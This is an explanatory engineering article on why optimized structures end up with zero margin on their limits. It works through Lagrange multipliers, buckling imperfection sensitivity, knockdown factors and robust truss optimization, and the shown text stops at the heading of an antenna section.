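# Engineering designs optimized to their limits, with no margin left

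## Why a constrained optimum ends up on its limits

Structural optimization uses calculation to find the best design, usually the lightest, for something that has to carry a load. Engineers use it on aircraft, car bodies, bridges and spacecraft, and much of the interest is financial. Vanderplaats estimates in *Structural optimization for statics, dynamics and beyond* that taking about 200 pounds off an airliner makes room for one more paying passenger for the life of the aircraft, and that taking a pound off a spacecraft can save about $20,000 a flight. The subject goes back at least to 1869, when Maxwell worked out lower bounds on the weight of trusses (frames made of straight bars). Engineers began using computers for it in the 1960s.

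Designs that come out of this search tend to sit exactly on one or more of the limits the engineer set, with no margin left. They can behave badly when the load, material or shape differs from what the calculation assumed. This follows from the mathematics of the problem, as the example of a single steel bar shows.

### The design problem

The design variables are the quantities that the engineer may change, such as the thickness of a plate. Write them together as x. The objective, f(x), is the quantity to make as small as possible. The constraints are the limits that the design must respect, and each one takes the form of a function g_i(x) that must not rise above zero. The general problem is then:

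minimize f(x) subject to g_i(x) ≤ 0, for i = 1, …, m

A stress limit fits this form once rearranged. For example, "stress at most 250" becomes "stress minus 250 is at most zero". To maximize a quantity, an engineer minimizes its negative.

The calculation takes everything else as given, including the loads, the strength of the material and the dimensions that can't change. The exact values assumed for these make up the nominal case. Margin is the difference between the load a design can bear and the load placed on it. A constraint is active when a design meets it exactly, so that g_i(x) = 0 and no margin remains.

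An optimization program uses only what people put into the problem, and some necessary parts are so obvious that they are easy to overlook. In *Optimization Methods for Engineering Design*, Parkinson, Balling and Hedengren (2013) use a truss of two steel tubes as their running example and warn against making the load a design variable, because the software would drive it to zero, leaving no need for a truss. Vanderplaats gives plate thickness a lower bound for a similar reason, since a plate can't have negative thickness.

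### A bar in tension

Take a steel bar that holds up a load averaging 100 kN, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The steel has a mean strength of 250 MPa, which is 250 newtons on every square millimetre. The one design variable is the bar's cross-sectional area A. Its mass is ρLA, where ρ is the density of steel and L the length, and the stress in it is the load F divided by A:

minimize ρLA subject to F/A − 250 ≤ 0

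Suppose the bar starts with an area of 1,000 square millimetres, a stress of 100 MPa and a weight of 7.85 kg per metre. It can be made thinner without violating any constraint, and each square millimetre removed saves 7.85 grams per metre. At 500 square millimetres the stress is 200 MPa. At 400 it reaches the limit of 250 MPa, and the bar weighs 3.14 kg per metre and has no margin. Because the weight keeps falling as the area shrinks, the lightest allowable bar must be at a limit.

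The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions generalize this to any number of variables and limits. They hold at a design that no small, permitted change can improve (provided the active limits are independent of one another in a technical sense), and there are four of them:

- The design respects every limit: g_i(x) ≤ 0.
- Each limit has a number attached to it, its Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative: λ_i ≥ 0.
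- Either the limit is active or its multiplier is zero: λ_i g_i(x) = 0.
- The pull of the objective and the push of the active limits cancel: ∇f(x) + Σ λ_i ∇g_i(x) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of rates at which a function changes as each design variable changes. The fourth condition means that any small change that would improve the objective would violate an active limit. The third means that limits with room to spare drop out of the problem.

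For the bar, the fourth condition is ρL − λF/A² = 0, so λ = ρLA²/F, or about 0.0126 kg per MPa for a bar one metre long. If we replace 250 with a general stress limit s, the lightest permitted bar has a mass of ρLF/s, and raising s slightly lowers that mass at a rate of ρLF/s². Since A = F/s, this rate equals λ. The multiplier is therefore the mass saved per unit increase in the stress limit, which here is about 12.6 grams per metre of bar for each megapascal.

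At the same rate, holding the stress to 249 MPa, one megapascal below the limit, adds about 12.6 grams. Keeping slack against a limit with a positive multiplier always worsens the objective, so a design with such slack is not yet the optimum.

Relaxing a limit does not restore margin either. In one version of the two-tube truss, the lightest design lies where the buckling and deflection limits meet. Parkinson and colleagues point out that loosening these limits gives a lighter truss, but that loosening either one far enough makes the stress limit, previously inactive, constrain the design. The lightest design then lies on the stress limit.

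Some optima touch no limit, because the objective itself gets worse in every direction away from them. On a hot pipe, for example, thin insulation wastes heat and thick insulation costs more than the heat it saves, so the cheapest thickness lies somewhere between. If that thickness is 60 mm and the space around the pipe allows 100 mm, the space limit has no influence. At such an optimum, called an interior optimum, every multiplier is zero and the conditions reduce to ∇f(x) = 0. An interior optimum also tolerates small errors. The cost curve is flat at its lowest point, so a slightly wrong thickness adds very little cost. Weight, by contrast, always falls when material is removed, so a minimum-weight design has to end on some limit, even if that limit is only the thinnest sheet the factory can buy.

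### What zero margin means

The figures of 100 kN and 250 MPa were averages. Real loads vary from day to day, and the strength of steel varies from batch to batch. Suppose that both vary symmetrically about their means, independently of each other. At 400 square millimetres the bar can bear 100 kN on average, which is also the average load, so the difference between capacity and load varies symmetrically about zero. The load therefore exceeds the capacity in half of such bars, and they fail.

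The amount of scatter does not change that fraction. Steel from a better mill and a more predictable load would make the typical shortfall smaller, but half the bars would still fall short. Engineers therefore don't size a bar on the two means alone, but put a safety factor between them.

Each additional active limit reduces the share of finished products that meet all of them. If a design has two active limits, and chance variation causes half of the products to violate each one, independently of the other, then only a quarter meet both. With five such limits, only (1/2)⁵, or one in 32, meet them all, and about 97% violate at least one.

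Independence is a strong assumption, and a simulation by Parkinson and colleagues shows how much it matters. They took a version of the truss in which the wall thickness could change as well. Its lightest design weighed 11.88 pounds, with the stress and buckling limits both active. They then simulated 100,000 copies, letting the load vary by up to 3% and the distance between the supports by up to an inch in sixty. The stress limit was broken in 49,812 copies and the buckling limit in 49,213, about half in each case. No copy broke the deflection limit, which had slack. But 56% of the copies broke at least one limit, against the 75% that independence would give. A heavier load both raises the stress and brings the truss closer to buckling, so most copies that broke one of these limits also broke the other. When Parkinson and colleagues tightened the limits to allow for the worst combination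 of load and distance between the supports, the truss weighed 12.36 pounds, 4% more than before, and none of 100,000 copies broke a limit.

A deterministic optimum is a design computed as if every input were known exactly. Du and Huang write in *Reliability-Based Design Optimization with Equality Constraints* that deterministic optimization usually pushes a design to its limits and leaves little or no room for errors in modelling or manufacture. Fleck, Kommenda and colleagues (2016) examined popular engineering design benchmarks, which researchers use to compare algorithms, and found that many published solutions quickly violate the constraints once production inaccuracies are taken into account.

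### Fully stressed design and its successor

Long before computers could search for an optimum, engineers aimed for zero margin by rule. In a fully stressed design, every member reaches its allowable stress under at least one of the loads the structure must carry. The reasoning is that a member which never reaches its limit contains material that could go. Stroud, in *Optimization of Composite Structures*, a NASA paper from the early 1980s, gives the recipe. Analyse the structure, then resize each member by the ratio of its stress to the allowable stress:

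new thickness = old thickness × (stress ÷ allowable stress)

The designer then analyses the structure again and repeats the resizing. The tension bar reaches its final size in one step, 1,000 × (100 ÷ 250) = 400, because the force in the bar does not depend on its size. Structures in which this holds for every member are statically determinate. *Structural Optimization* (Vanderplaats, 1982) states that for these structures the fully stressed design is also the lightest if stress is the only concern.

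A second rule extended the idea from members to failure modes. It held that the lightest structure reaches all its failure modes at the same load, since extra strength against any one of them adds unnecessary weight. Stroud describes how a designer would apply this to a flat metal panel with upright ribs, which has four dimensions to choose. Rules of thumb about proportions settle two of them. The designer then sets the load at which the whole panel buckles and the load at which its individual plates buckle equal to the applied load, which gives two equations for the remaining two dimensions. The rule worked in theory, but real columns designed this way turned out to be unusually sensitive to small errors in shape.

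Both rules assume that the designer knows beforehand which limits will be active. In 1960 Lucien Schmit dropped that assumption by treating structural design as a problem in mathematical programming, which minimizes a function under inequality constraints. The designer lists every limit that might matter under every load, and the computer determines which ones are active at the optimum. According to Vanderplaats, Schmit used a simple example to show that the lightest structure need not be fully stressed, which startled engineers used to the simultaneous-failure rule. In a frame with more bars than it needs to stand up, the load divides among the bars according to their stiffness. Resizing one bar therefore changes the forces in the others, and driving every bar to its limit can waste material.

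Even given Schmit's result, the lightest design has no margin on some limits, often several at once. When Stroud optimized an aluminium panel by the newer method, four different patterns of buckling occurred at the same load, although nobody had required this.

### Written limits and unmodelled requirements

The lost margins discussed so far were all against limits in the problem, but an optimizer can also remove margin against things the problem leaves out. Suppose that an earlier engineer had always used 500 square millimetres for the steel bar, out of habit. The extra 100 square millimetres held the stress to 200 MPa and also allowed for some rust and for a nick from a dropped tool. An optimizer that trims the bar to 400 removes all of this margin, but the results show only that the stress is now at its limit. The rust allowance is an unmodelled requirement. It appears in neither the objective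 nor the constraints, so it has no g_i and therefore no multiplier. Metal that serves only as a rust allowance adds weight and satisfies no constraint, so the optimum does not include it.

Stroud's paper describes a ribbed panel of graphite-epoxy, a material of stiff fibres set in resin, optimized to carry a compressive load at one temperature. The program could choose the thicknesses and the angle of the fibres in the skin. It arrived at a design in which, at that temperature, the ribs carried nearly all the load and the skin was only a tenth of a millimetre thick. Because the surrounding structure kept the panel from expanding, warming it by 13 K put the skin into compression. At 18 K above the design temperature, the panel's buckling load had dropped to 20% of the design load. Temperature hardly affected a similar panel with its skin fibres fixed at 45 degrees. Stroud notes that the skin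 can buckle without the panel collapsing, and that the panel might carry far more where buckling is acceptable. The optimized panel met its buckling limit exactly at the design temperature, but lost most of its buckling capacity when warmed because the problem set no buckling limit for other temperatures.

He gives a simpler case in a footnote. A graphite-epoxy sheet designed only for strength under a pull in one direction ends up with all its fibres along that direction, and it can carry very little once a load across them is added. A metal plate sized for the same pull has no comparable weakness, because metal is about as strong one way as the other and the designer can't remove the sideways strength to save weight. In the composite, sideways strength is a separate choice that adds weight, so an optimization that includes no sideways load leaves it out. More design freedom therefore lets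 an optimizer remove more of the protection that nobody specified.

The two losses of margin need different fixes. An engineer who wants margin against a written limit can tighten the limit, and the multiplier predicts roughly how much this will worsen the objective. For off-design loads and imperfections, Stroud's remedy is to add them to the problem as further load conditions, though this covers only the ones that somebody thinks to add.

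## Columns sized so that every failure mode arrives at once

The rule that the lightest structure reaches all its failure modes at the same load assumes a perfect shape. Real columns are slightly bent and real panels are slightly wavy, and a design that follows the rule can lose a large share of its strength because of flaws that are hard to see. How much it loses depends on how the structure behaves just after it buckles.

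### Buckling and what follows it

A thin ruler pressed between two hands first shortens very slightly. At a certain load it buckles, bowing out to one side even though the material is far from breaking. For a slender column, this load is called the Euler load, after the mathematician Leonhard Euler. It depends on the column's length and thickness and on the material's stiffness, but not on the material's strength.

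A perfect column can in principle stay straight at any load, but at the buckling load a second set of equilibrium states appears, in which the column is bent. Engineers call this branching point a bifurcation and the bent states beyond it the post-buckling path. *Buckling of Shells* (Bushnell, 1981) compares the unbent structure with a ball. Below the buckling load, the ball sits in a hollow and returns if pushed. At the buckling load it sits on a flat surface, and at higher loads it sits on a peak.

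After a structure buckles, the load it can hold may rise or fall as it deforms further. A flat plate supported at its edges buckles into waves and can then carry more load, so its post-buckling path is stable. A thin cylinder squeezed from end to end holds less load the further it buckles, so its path is unstable, and under a dead weight it collapses as soon as it starts to buckle.

Real structures have no exact bifurcation because they are slightly bent before loading and bend further as soon as it begins. If the post-buckling path is stable, a slightly bent structure can pass the theoretical buckling load without sudden failure. If the path is unstable, the load rises to a peak below the theoretical value and then drops. That peak is the structure's real strength, and imperfection sensitivity is the rate at which it falls as the initial shape errors grow.

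### Koiter's two-thirds law

Koiter (1945), in *The Stability of Elastic Equilibrium*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, worked out how much strength a small imperfection costs. Take a column that can buckle equally well to either side and weakens whichever way it goes. Let θ be the angle at which it leans and θ₀ the lean it had before loading. For small angles, the load P it can hold, as a fraction of the perfect column's buckling load P_c, is roughly

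P/P_c = 1 − cθ² − θ₀/θ

The number c measures how fast the perfect column weakens as it leans. The last term is the effect of the initial lean, and it shrinks as θ grows, while the middle term gets larger. The load therefore peaks at an intermediate angle. Setting the slope to zero gives θ³ = θ₀/(2c), and putting this angle back into the formula gives the peak load:

P_max/P_c = 1 − Sθ₀^(2/3), where S = 3c^(1/3)/2^(2/3)

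The loss grows with the two-thirds power of the imperfection, so even a small error can cause a large loss. An initial lean of one thousandth becomes one hundredth in the formula, before it is multiplied by S. The loss also shrinks more slowly than the error, so a builder must cut the error to an eighth to cut the loss to a quarter. The formula holds only for very small imperfections.

### A column on three limits

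Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, applied the law to a column with only two design variables. The column stands fixed at its base, has length L and a solid square cross-section of side b, and carries a weight on top. They modelled it as a rigid bar on a spring that resists rotation. The stiffness of the material, E, is fixed, and the designer chooses the side b and the yield strength σ_y, the stress at which the material gives way permanently. The cost is yield strength times area times length:

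C = σ_y b² L

A perfectly straight column can fail in two ways. It squashes when the stress reaches the yield strength, at a load of N_p = σ_y b². It buckles at P_E = 3EI/L², where I = b⁴/12 is the square section's resistance to bending, so that P_E = Eb⁴/(4L²). Kouhia and colleagues removed the units by writing η = σ_y/E, ξ = b/L and β = P_d/(EL²), where P_d is the load that the column must carry. The problem then becomes:

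minimize ηξ² subject to ηξ² ≥ β (no squashing) and ξ⁴ ≥ 4β (no buckling)

In what they call the naive optimum, the design load, the squash load and the buckling load all coincide. Both constraints are then equalities, with the solution

ξ = (4β)^(1/4) and η = ½√β

For β = 25 × 10⁻⁶ this gives ξ = 0.1 and η = 0.0025, so the column is 10 times as long as it is wide and its stiffness is 400 times its yield strength. A steel column with these ratios could be one metre tall and 100 mm square, with a stiffness of 200,000 MPa and a yield strength of 500 MPa. It squashes at 500 × 100² newtons, or 5,000 kN, and buckles at 200,000 × 100⁴/(4 × 1,000²) newtons, also 5,000 kN.

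The cost equals the squash load times the length, so every column that just avoids squashing costs the same, and cost alone does not force the choice of the naive optimum. A column 120 mm square in 347 MPa steel has the same cost and squash load as the naive optimum, but its buckling load is twice as high and it weighs 44% more. The naive optimum is the lightest of these columns and the only one with no margin against buckling.

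If the spring stayed elastic, having no margin would do little harm, because the load on the leaning column would rise slightly after buckling. But the naive optimum reaches its yield stress at the load at which it starts to buckle. Bending adds to the compression on one side of the column, and the steel there has no strength left to resist it. The formula for the largest bending moment that the section can bear shows the effect:

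M_p = ¼σ_y b³[1 − (N/N_p)²]

Here N is the compressive force. When N reaches the squash load N_p, the bending strength is zero.

Kouhia and colleagues modelled yielding by giving the spring a resistance that levels off as the bending moment approaches M_p. Their equilibrium equations for the one-metre column give the following peak loads, as shares of the 5,000 kN design load.

| Initial lean at the top | Peak load if compression does not reduce bending strength | Peak load if it does |
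|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 mm | 97% | 61% |
| 1 mm | 86% | 58% |
| 5 mm | 67% | 50% |

In the table's middle column, a lean of a tenth of a millimetre reduces the strength by 3% and a lean of one millimetre reduces it by 14%. In the table's more realistic last column, even a perfectly straight column falls well short of its design load, because the spring softens as the compression builds up. These figures come from the full equations because Koiter's law overstates the loss at a lean of several millimetres.

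Kouhia and colleagues then minimized cost and imperfection sensitivity together, and required the column to carry its load with an initial lean of 5 mm per metre. Whether they gave most of the weight to cost or to sensitivity, the best column used the weakest material allowed and was as stocky as possible. Including sensitivity moved the optimum away from the point where the failure loads coincide and onto the lower limit on material strength. Having no slack at that limit is harmless in itself, because it restricts the choice of steel rather than the load the column can bear. The result does depend on the assumption that the price of steel rises in proportion to its strength. If strong steel were cheaper than that, the stocky column would cost more than the slender one, so reducing sensitivity would raise the cost.

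### Two harmless modes that interact

Thompson and Hunt argued in "Dangers of structural optimization" (1974) that optimization tends to cause this kind of problem in general. When an optimizer makes several buckling loads coincide, several post-buckling paths start from the same point. They called this compound branching, and the combined path is often unstable even if each buckling mode is harmless by itself.

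The standard example is the column in van der Neut's *The interaction of buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members* (1968). Two thin flat flanges carry all the load, and the webs joining them hold them apart but add no lengthwise stiffness. The flanges can go wavy, which is local buckling, or the whole column can bow. Local buckling is stable, as in any flat plate with supported edges, but a buckled flange has only about 41% of its original stiffness against further shortening.

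Suppose that the flanges buckle at a stress of 100 MPa, and that this reduces a column's Euler stress to 41% of its original value. A short column with an Euler stress of 300 MPa survives, because its Euler stress falls to about 122 MPa and it can carry more load until it reaches that stress. A longer column with an Euler stress of 150 MPa collapses at once, because its Euler stress falls to about 61 MPa and it is already carrying 100 MPa.

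Van der Neut later sent Bushnell a more exact version of the argument. As the column starts to bow, only the flange on the inside of the bend loses stiffness, so the column keeps 58% of its resistance to bending. By this reasoning, columns are unstable if their length is between 76% and 100% of the length at which the local and Euler stresses are equal.

Imperfections make the loss of stiffness start earlier. A slightly wavy flange gets wavier as the load grows, so it softens gradually, and the column can bow before the stress reaches either theoretical value. Van der Neut found the greatest loss where those two values are equal, which is the condition the simultaneous-failure rule requires. In 1973, Thompson and Supple described such losses as the erosion of an optimum by compound branching.

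Experiments support the calculation. Thompson, Tulk and Walker, whose tests Bushnell reports, made ribbed panels from epoxy plastic and heated, loaded and cooled them so that small waves froze into the skin. They also loaded the panels off centre to imitate an overall bow. Strength was most sensitive to both kinds of error in panels whose local and overall buckling loads coincided. Shen and Wadee (2017), in *Imperfection sensitivity of thin-walled rectangular hollow section struts susceptible to interactive buckling*, found the same high sensitivity in steel box columns with close buckling loads. Local waves mattered relatively more where overall buckling came first, and an overall bow where local buckling came first. Ye (2018) explains in *Experimental investigation of local flexural interactive buckling of cold formed steel* that the problem is common in cold-formed steel because the forming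 process usually limits wall thickness to less than 6 to 8 mm.

Some structures have coincident modes even without optimization. The theoretical buckling stress of a thin cylinder under end load is about 0.6Eh/a, where h is the wall thickness and a the radius. This stress does not depend on the number of waves in the buckling pattern, so many patterns can occur at nearly the same load, and a small dent almost anywhere resembles one of them. Peek and Triantafyllidis, in *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members*, note that imperfections can reduce such a cylinder's strength by a factor of five or more.

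A dome in Bucharest, built as a lattice of bars, failed at an estimated 40% of the theoretical buckling load of a perfect dome. The estimate shows how far a real lattice can fall short of theory, but it does not separate the effect of imperfections from other possible causes.

Peek and Triantafyllidis worked out which errors most weaken a lattice whose bars all buckle at the same load. Bent bars and off-centre joints reduce its strength according to the two-thirds law. Misplaced joints and bars of the wrong length have a much weaker effect when the errors are small. The calculated sensitivity to errors becomes infinite as the buckling load of single bars approaches that of the whole frame. Peek and Triantafyllidis warn against taking this literally, because the law behind it holds only for infinitesimal errors, while real errors are finite and cause a finite loss of strength.

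### Whether the coincident design still wins

A coincident design that is highly sensitive to imperfections might still be a good one, because it could lose a third of its strength and still carry more than any other design of the same weight. Several researchers tested this by including imperfections in the problem and optimizing again.

In 1972, Thompson and Lewis compared versions of van der Neut's column with equal weight but different proportions. As the flanges became wavier, the best achievable load dropped steeply from the theoretical peak, but the best proportions changed much less. With small imperfections, the best column had an Euler load slightly below its local buckling load. With larger ones, the best Euler load rose again relative to the local buckling load. Bushnell concludes that a fairly well-made box column should have an Euler load a bit below its local buckling load.

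Crawford and Hedgepeth studied lattice columns and sandwich panels whose parts were initially wavy. Both structures were sensitive to the waviness, the columns more so, but Crawford and Hedgepeth found no great penalty for choosing the proportions by the old rule. Maquoi and Massonnet plotted the strength of square box columns of constant weight against the ratio of the two buckling loads. Shen and Wadee report that the curves were very flat near the point where the loads are equal, without the sharp peak predicted by theory, so designs on either side of that point were about as strong.

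Tvergaard's results for ribbed panels are more mixed. For some rib spacings, fairly small imperfections removed the peak near simultaneous buckling. The panels carried their greatest load above the stress at which the skin buckled locally. An engineer who also wanted the panel to stay stiff at high loads would usually do better to let overall buckling come first. Tvergaard and others also found that large imperfections do far less extra harm than Koiter's law suggests.

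On this evidence, the simultaneous-failure rule gives reasonable proportions for many columns and panels, but treating the calculated buckling load as the strength badly overestimates what they can carry. In *Imperfection Sensitivity*, Bushnell (2011) classifies optimized ribbed flat panels as moderately sensitive to imperfections, a class below thin unstiffened cylinders and spheres.

A coincident design also leaves no room for mistakes in the buckling calculation. Bushnell describes a cylinder with internal rings that a program had optimized, using simple formulas, to withstand an outside pressure of 1,820 psi. The design was at its limit for four kinds of buckling, from waves in the skin to collapse of the whole cylinder. In a more accurate analysis, which let the cross-sections of the rings deform, even a perfectly shaped cylinder buckled at 1,646 psi, about 10% below the design pressure.

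### Knockdown factors and assumed imperfections

Engineers usually protect thin shells by multiplying the theoretical buckling load by a knockdown factor, a number below one derived from tests. Bushnell's 2011 review shows test results for cylinders under end load. Most buckled far below the theoretical load, but about 95% exceeded the recommended design curve. The curve falls as the wall gets thinner relative to the radius, because an error of a given size is then larger relative to the wall's thickness.

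A knockdown factor taken from plain cylinders fits ribbed or pressurized ones poorly. Almroth, Burns and Pittner therefore combined the test data with Koiter's theory. They converted each complex shell into a plain cylinder of equivalent thickness and read off its knockdown factor. They inferred the size of imperfection that would produce this factor, then calculated how an imperfection of that size would affect the real design. They compared the results with tests of more than 250 cylinders of many types. When they used a curve meant to be safe in 99% of cases, every cylinder failed above its predicted design load, but a 90% curve was not entirely safe. In 1981, Bushnell called the method an interim solution.

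Another approach is to include the imperfection in the optimization problem. Bushnell (2007), in *Optimization of an Axially Compressed Ring and Stringer Stiffened Cylindrical Shell*, compares several versions of an aluminium cylinder with ribs outside and rings inside. The cylinder is 75 inches long and 50 inches across, and must carry 3,000 pounds per inch of its edge. The weights are for half the shell.

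| Assumption in the optimization | Weight |
|---|---|
| Perfect shape | 31.81 lb |
| Assumed imperfection, which the program may adjust (four versions) | 39.40–41.89 lb |
| Perfect shape, but twice the load | 46.83 lb |
| Assumed imperfection of fixed size | 56.28 lb |

Doubling the load has the same purpose as a knockdown factor of one half, and Bushnell describes it as a widely used option that makes a heavy shell. The four versions with an adjustable imperfection weigh 11% to 16% less than that shell and 24% to 32% more than the perfect shell, which nobody can build.

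The extra metal also goes to different places. The optimized perfect shell has almost no margin against overall buckling, while the lightest of the imperfect designs would buckle as a whole at about 1.9 times the design load if its shape were perfect. An imperfect shell bends more and more as the load approaches the overall buckling load. In the simplest model, the extra deflection is the initial imperfection divided by (P_c/P − 1), where P is the applied load and P_c is the buckling load. If the buckling load is 5% above the applied load, the extra deflection is 20 times the initial imperfection, and if it is 90% above, only about 1.1 times. The larger deflection would overstress the skin and ribs, so the program kept the overall buckling load well above the design load, which separated the failure modes without any instruction to do so.

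In the new optimum, several margins against local buckling and stress are still close to zero, and they hold only for the imperfection that Bushnell assumed. When he checked the four designs with a more detailed simulation of elastic collapse, they failed at 4% to 13% above the design load.

The weight therefore depends heavily on the choice of imperfection. With the other settings unchanged, preventing the program from adjusting the imperfection raised the weight from 40.94 to 56.28 pounds. Bushnell considers the heavier shell too conservative, since an inspector could probably detect such a large imperfection easily. For thin-walled steel members, Shen and Wadee find no real consensus on how to determine the size and distribution of the imperfections that occur in practice. They also warn that the Direct Strength Method, a procedure for sizing such members, can overestimate the strength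 of box columns whose buckling modes interact. They propose a corrected formula.

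## Trusses and antennas that work only for the exact data

The columns and shells above lost strength because their shape differed from the one in the calculation. A truss can have exactly the calculated shape and still fail under a load slightly different from the assumed one, and an antenna can become useless because its amplifiers are off by a tenth of a percent. Robust optimization is the branch of mathematics that deals with such cases. The engineer specifies an uncertainty set, the collection of loads, data or errors that the design must withstand, and the computer looks for the design with the best worst-case performance over that set.

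### Distributing a fixed volume of material

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997), in *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, started from a standard problem. The engineer fixes the positions of the joints, or nodes, and draws every bar that might connect two of them. The computer then distributes a fixed volume of material among these bars so that the truss deforms as little as possible under a given load. Bars that receive no material are left out, so the calculation determines both the layout of the truss and the thickness of its bars.

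Let t_i be the volume of bar i and V the total volume. Let f list the forces on the free nodes and x the distances that those nodes move. Each bar adds stiffness in proportion to its volume, so the stiffness of the whole truss is a matrix A(t) = Σ t_i A_i, where A_i depends on the position and material of bar i. The nodes move until the bars balance the forces, which happens when A(t)x = f. The compliance is fᵀx, the forces multiplied by the movements they cause, and the problem is:

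minimize fᵀx subject to A(t)x = f, Σ t_i = V and t_i ≥ 0

If the bars can't balance the forces, the compliance counts as infinite. The problem includes no load other than f, so it leaves out the requirement that the truss also be stiff under other loads.

The smallest example has two rows of three nodes. The left-hand node of each row is fixed, and a force acts on each of the other four. The optimal truss has five bars and a compliance of 16.000. A single horizontal bar holds the right-hand node of one row. Any force on that node that is not exactly horizontal, however small, swings the bar around its other end, and the compliance becomes infinite.

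The truss collapses because it has too few bars. Its four free nodes can move in eight independent ways in the plane, and each bar resists only one combination of these movements. Five bars therefore leave at least three independent combinations unresisted. The design load pushes in none of these directions, so the compliance under that load does not reveal the problem.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then reoptimized the truss for the design load together with stray loads up to a tenth of its size in every other direction. The new truss has eight bars, the fewest that could hold it rigid. The three extra bars take only 3.5% of the volume. Compliance under the design load rises 0.9%, to 16.148, and the worst compliance over the set of loads is 17.400.

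The second example is a cantilever, a frame that sticks out from a wall. Its nodes form a 9-by-9 grid with the left column fixed, and the load pulls down on the middle node of the right column. There are 2,040 possible bars, but the optimal design connects only 12 of the 81 nodes. With this design's compliance scaled to 1, a stray force of 0.5% of the design load at the wrong node gives a compliance of more than 8.4.

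Compliance grows with the square of the load, because it multiplies the force by a movement that is proportional to the force. A stray force of 10% of the design load is 20 times larger than one of 0.5%, so it gives 400 times the compliance, or more than 3,360. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) reports this figure for the same truss. It is not a realistic prediction, because the model assumes small movements and a real truss would collapse before its compliance got that high.

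To repair the design, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski kept its 12 nodes, allowed all 66 possible bars between them, and optimized for stray loads of up to 10% at any of the ten free nodes. The compliance under the design load rose by 0.24%, to 1.0024. For the worst load in the set, the 1997 paper gives a compliance of 1.03 and the 2002 paper gives 1.003, both far below 3,360.

### One condition for infinitely many loads

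Engineers usually add further load conditions, as Stroud recommended, for a total of three to five, but a stray force can have any direction and so short a list can't cover them all. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski replaced the list with an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions:

M = {Qe : eᵀe ≤ 1}

Here e ranges over a ball of radius one, which the matrix Q stretches into an ellipsoid. In the simplest case, the first column of Q is the design load f, and the other columns are stray loads of size r, perpendicular to f and to one another. The ellipsoid then contains the full design load, every small load up to size r, and mixtures of the two.

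The task is to find the truss whose worst compliance over M is smallest. The derivation begins by writing compliance as a maximum. For a fixed load f, the expression 2fᵀu − uᵀA(t)u is largest when A(t)u = f, and its value there is the compliance. The worst compliance over the ellipsoid is therefore the largest value of

2(Qe)ᵀu − uᵀA(t)u

over all movements u and all e of length at most one. This worst value is at most τ exactly when

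τ − 2(Qe)ᵀu + uᵀA(t)u ≥ 0

for all such u and e. The worst case has e of length one, so we can write τeᵀe in place of τ. Every term is now quadratic, and scaling u and e together does not change the sign of the sum. The inequality must therefore hold for every u and e, whatever their length. This is the definition of a positive semidefinite matrix, one whose quadratic form is never negative. The robust problem becomes:

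minimize τ subject to [τI, Qᵀ; Q, A(t)] ⪰ 0, Σ t_i = V and t_i ≥ 0

The semicolon separates the two rows of the matrix, I is the identity matrix, and ⪰ 0 means positive semidefinite. This single matrix condition covers infinitely many loads. Because each entry is constant or linear in τ and the bar volumes, the problem is a semidefinite program, which standard algorithms can solve efficiently.

If Q is a ball of radius one, the condition means that the truss has a stiffness of at least 1/τ in every direction. The five-bar truss has no stiffness in some directions, so it violates the condition for every finite τ.

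The engineer must decide which nodes the stray loads may act on. If the ellipsoid includes a force at a node, the truss must reach that node, so an ellipsoid covering all 81 nodes of the grid would make the truss connect to nodes it doesn't need. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore first found the ordinary optimum of the cantilever and then protected only the nodes it used. In other cases they protected the nodes where the design load acts.

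### Where robustness is cheap and where it is expensive

The same paper includes trusses shaped like pyramids with the top cut off, which show where the extra material goes. Each has three, four or five nodes at the top and the same number on the ground. The design load twists the top with forces that are almost horizontal. If the forces were exactly horizontal, the optimal truss would have no horizontal bars around the top and would be completely unstable. Because the forces tilt slightly, the optimal truss has these bars, but in the three-sided pyramid they make up only 0.0012% of the volume.

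A stray load of 10% of the design load, applied in the worst direction, produced a compliance 2.7 to 12.2 times the nominal value, and one of 30% produced 25 to 110 times. The robust designs, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski optimized for stray loads of up to 30%, use the same bars in different thicknesses. In the three-sided pyramid, the horizontal bars take about 0.1% of the volume, roughly 80 times as much as before. The compliance under the design load rose by less than 0.3% in all three pyramids.

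The repair needs so little material because the compliance under a load is inversely proportional to the volume of the bars that resist it. Making the horizontal bars 80 times larger divides the compliance they control by about 80. In the three-sided pyramid, this reduces the compliance under a 30% stray load from 67.8 to about 0.85, below the compliance under the design load. The other bars lose a fraction of a percent of their volume and soften by a similar fraction.

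The result was different when the design had to carry several planned loads. In a second group of pyramids, the twisting forces acted one at a time, and the ordinary design minimized the largest compliance that any of them produced. The table shows compliances relative to that minimum, with stray loads of up to 30%.

| Top nodes | Ordinary design, planned loads | Ordinary design, whole ellipsoid | Robust design, planned loads | Robust design, whole ellipsoid |
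|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 37.72 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

Under the planned loads, the robust designs were 9%, 29% and 56% worse than the ordinary ones. The robust design still seems worthwhile for the four-sided pyramid, since the ordinary design does very badly under stray loads, but not for the five-sided pyramid, where the robust design is 56% worse under the planned loads and improves the worst case by only 8%.

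Part of the penalty arises because an ellipsoid that contains each planned force also contains mixtures in which several act at once, although the original problem assumed that they never do. In the three-sided pyramid, the ordinary design had a worst compliance of 1.27 whether the stray loads were limited to 10% or 30%. The worst load must have been a mixture of planned forces, since a stray load would have produced a higher compliance at the 30% limit.

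The robust problem also minimizes only the worst-case compliance, so the compliance under the planned loads can rise to that value, as it does in the last two columns. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found it hard to say which designs were better and proposed a second step. The engineer lets the worst-case compliance exceed its minimum by, say, 10%, and then minimizes the compliance under the planned loads within that limit. For the five-sided pyramid, the limit would be about 1.72. The ordinary design meets it, with a worst-case compliance of 1.69, so the second step would select that design and remove the whole 56% penalty.

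### An antenna of forty rings

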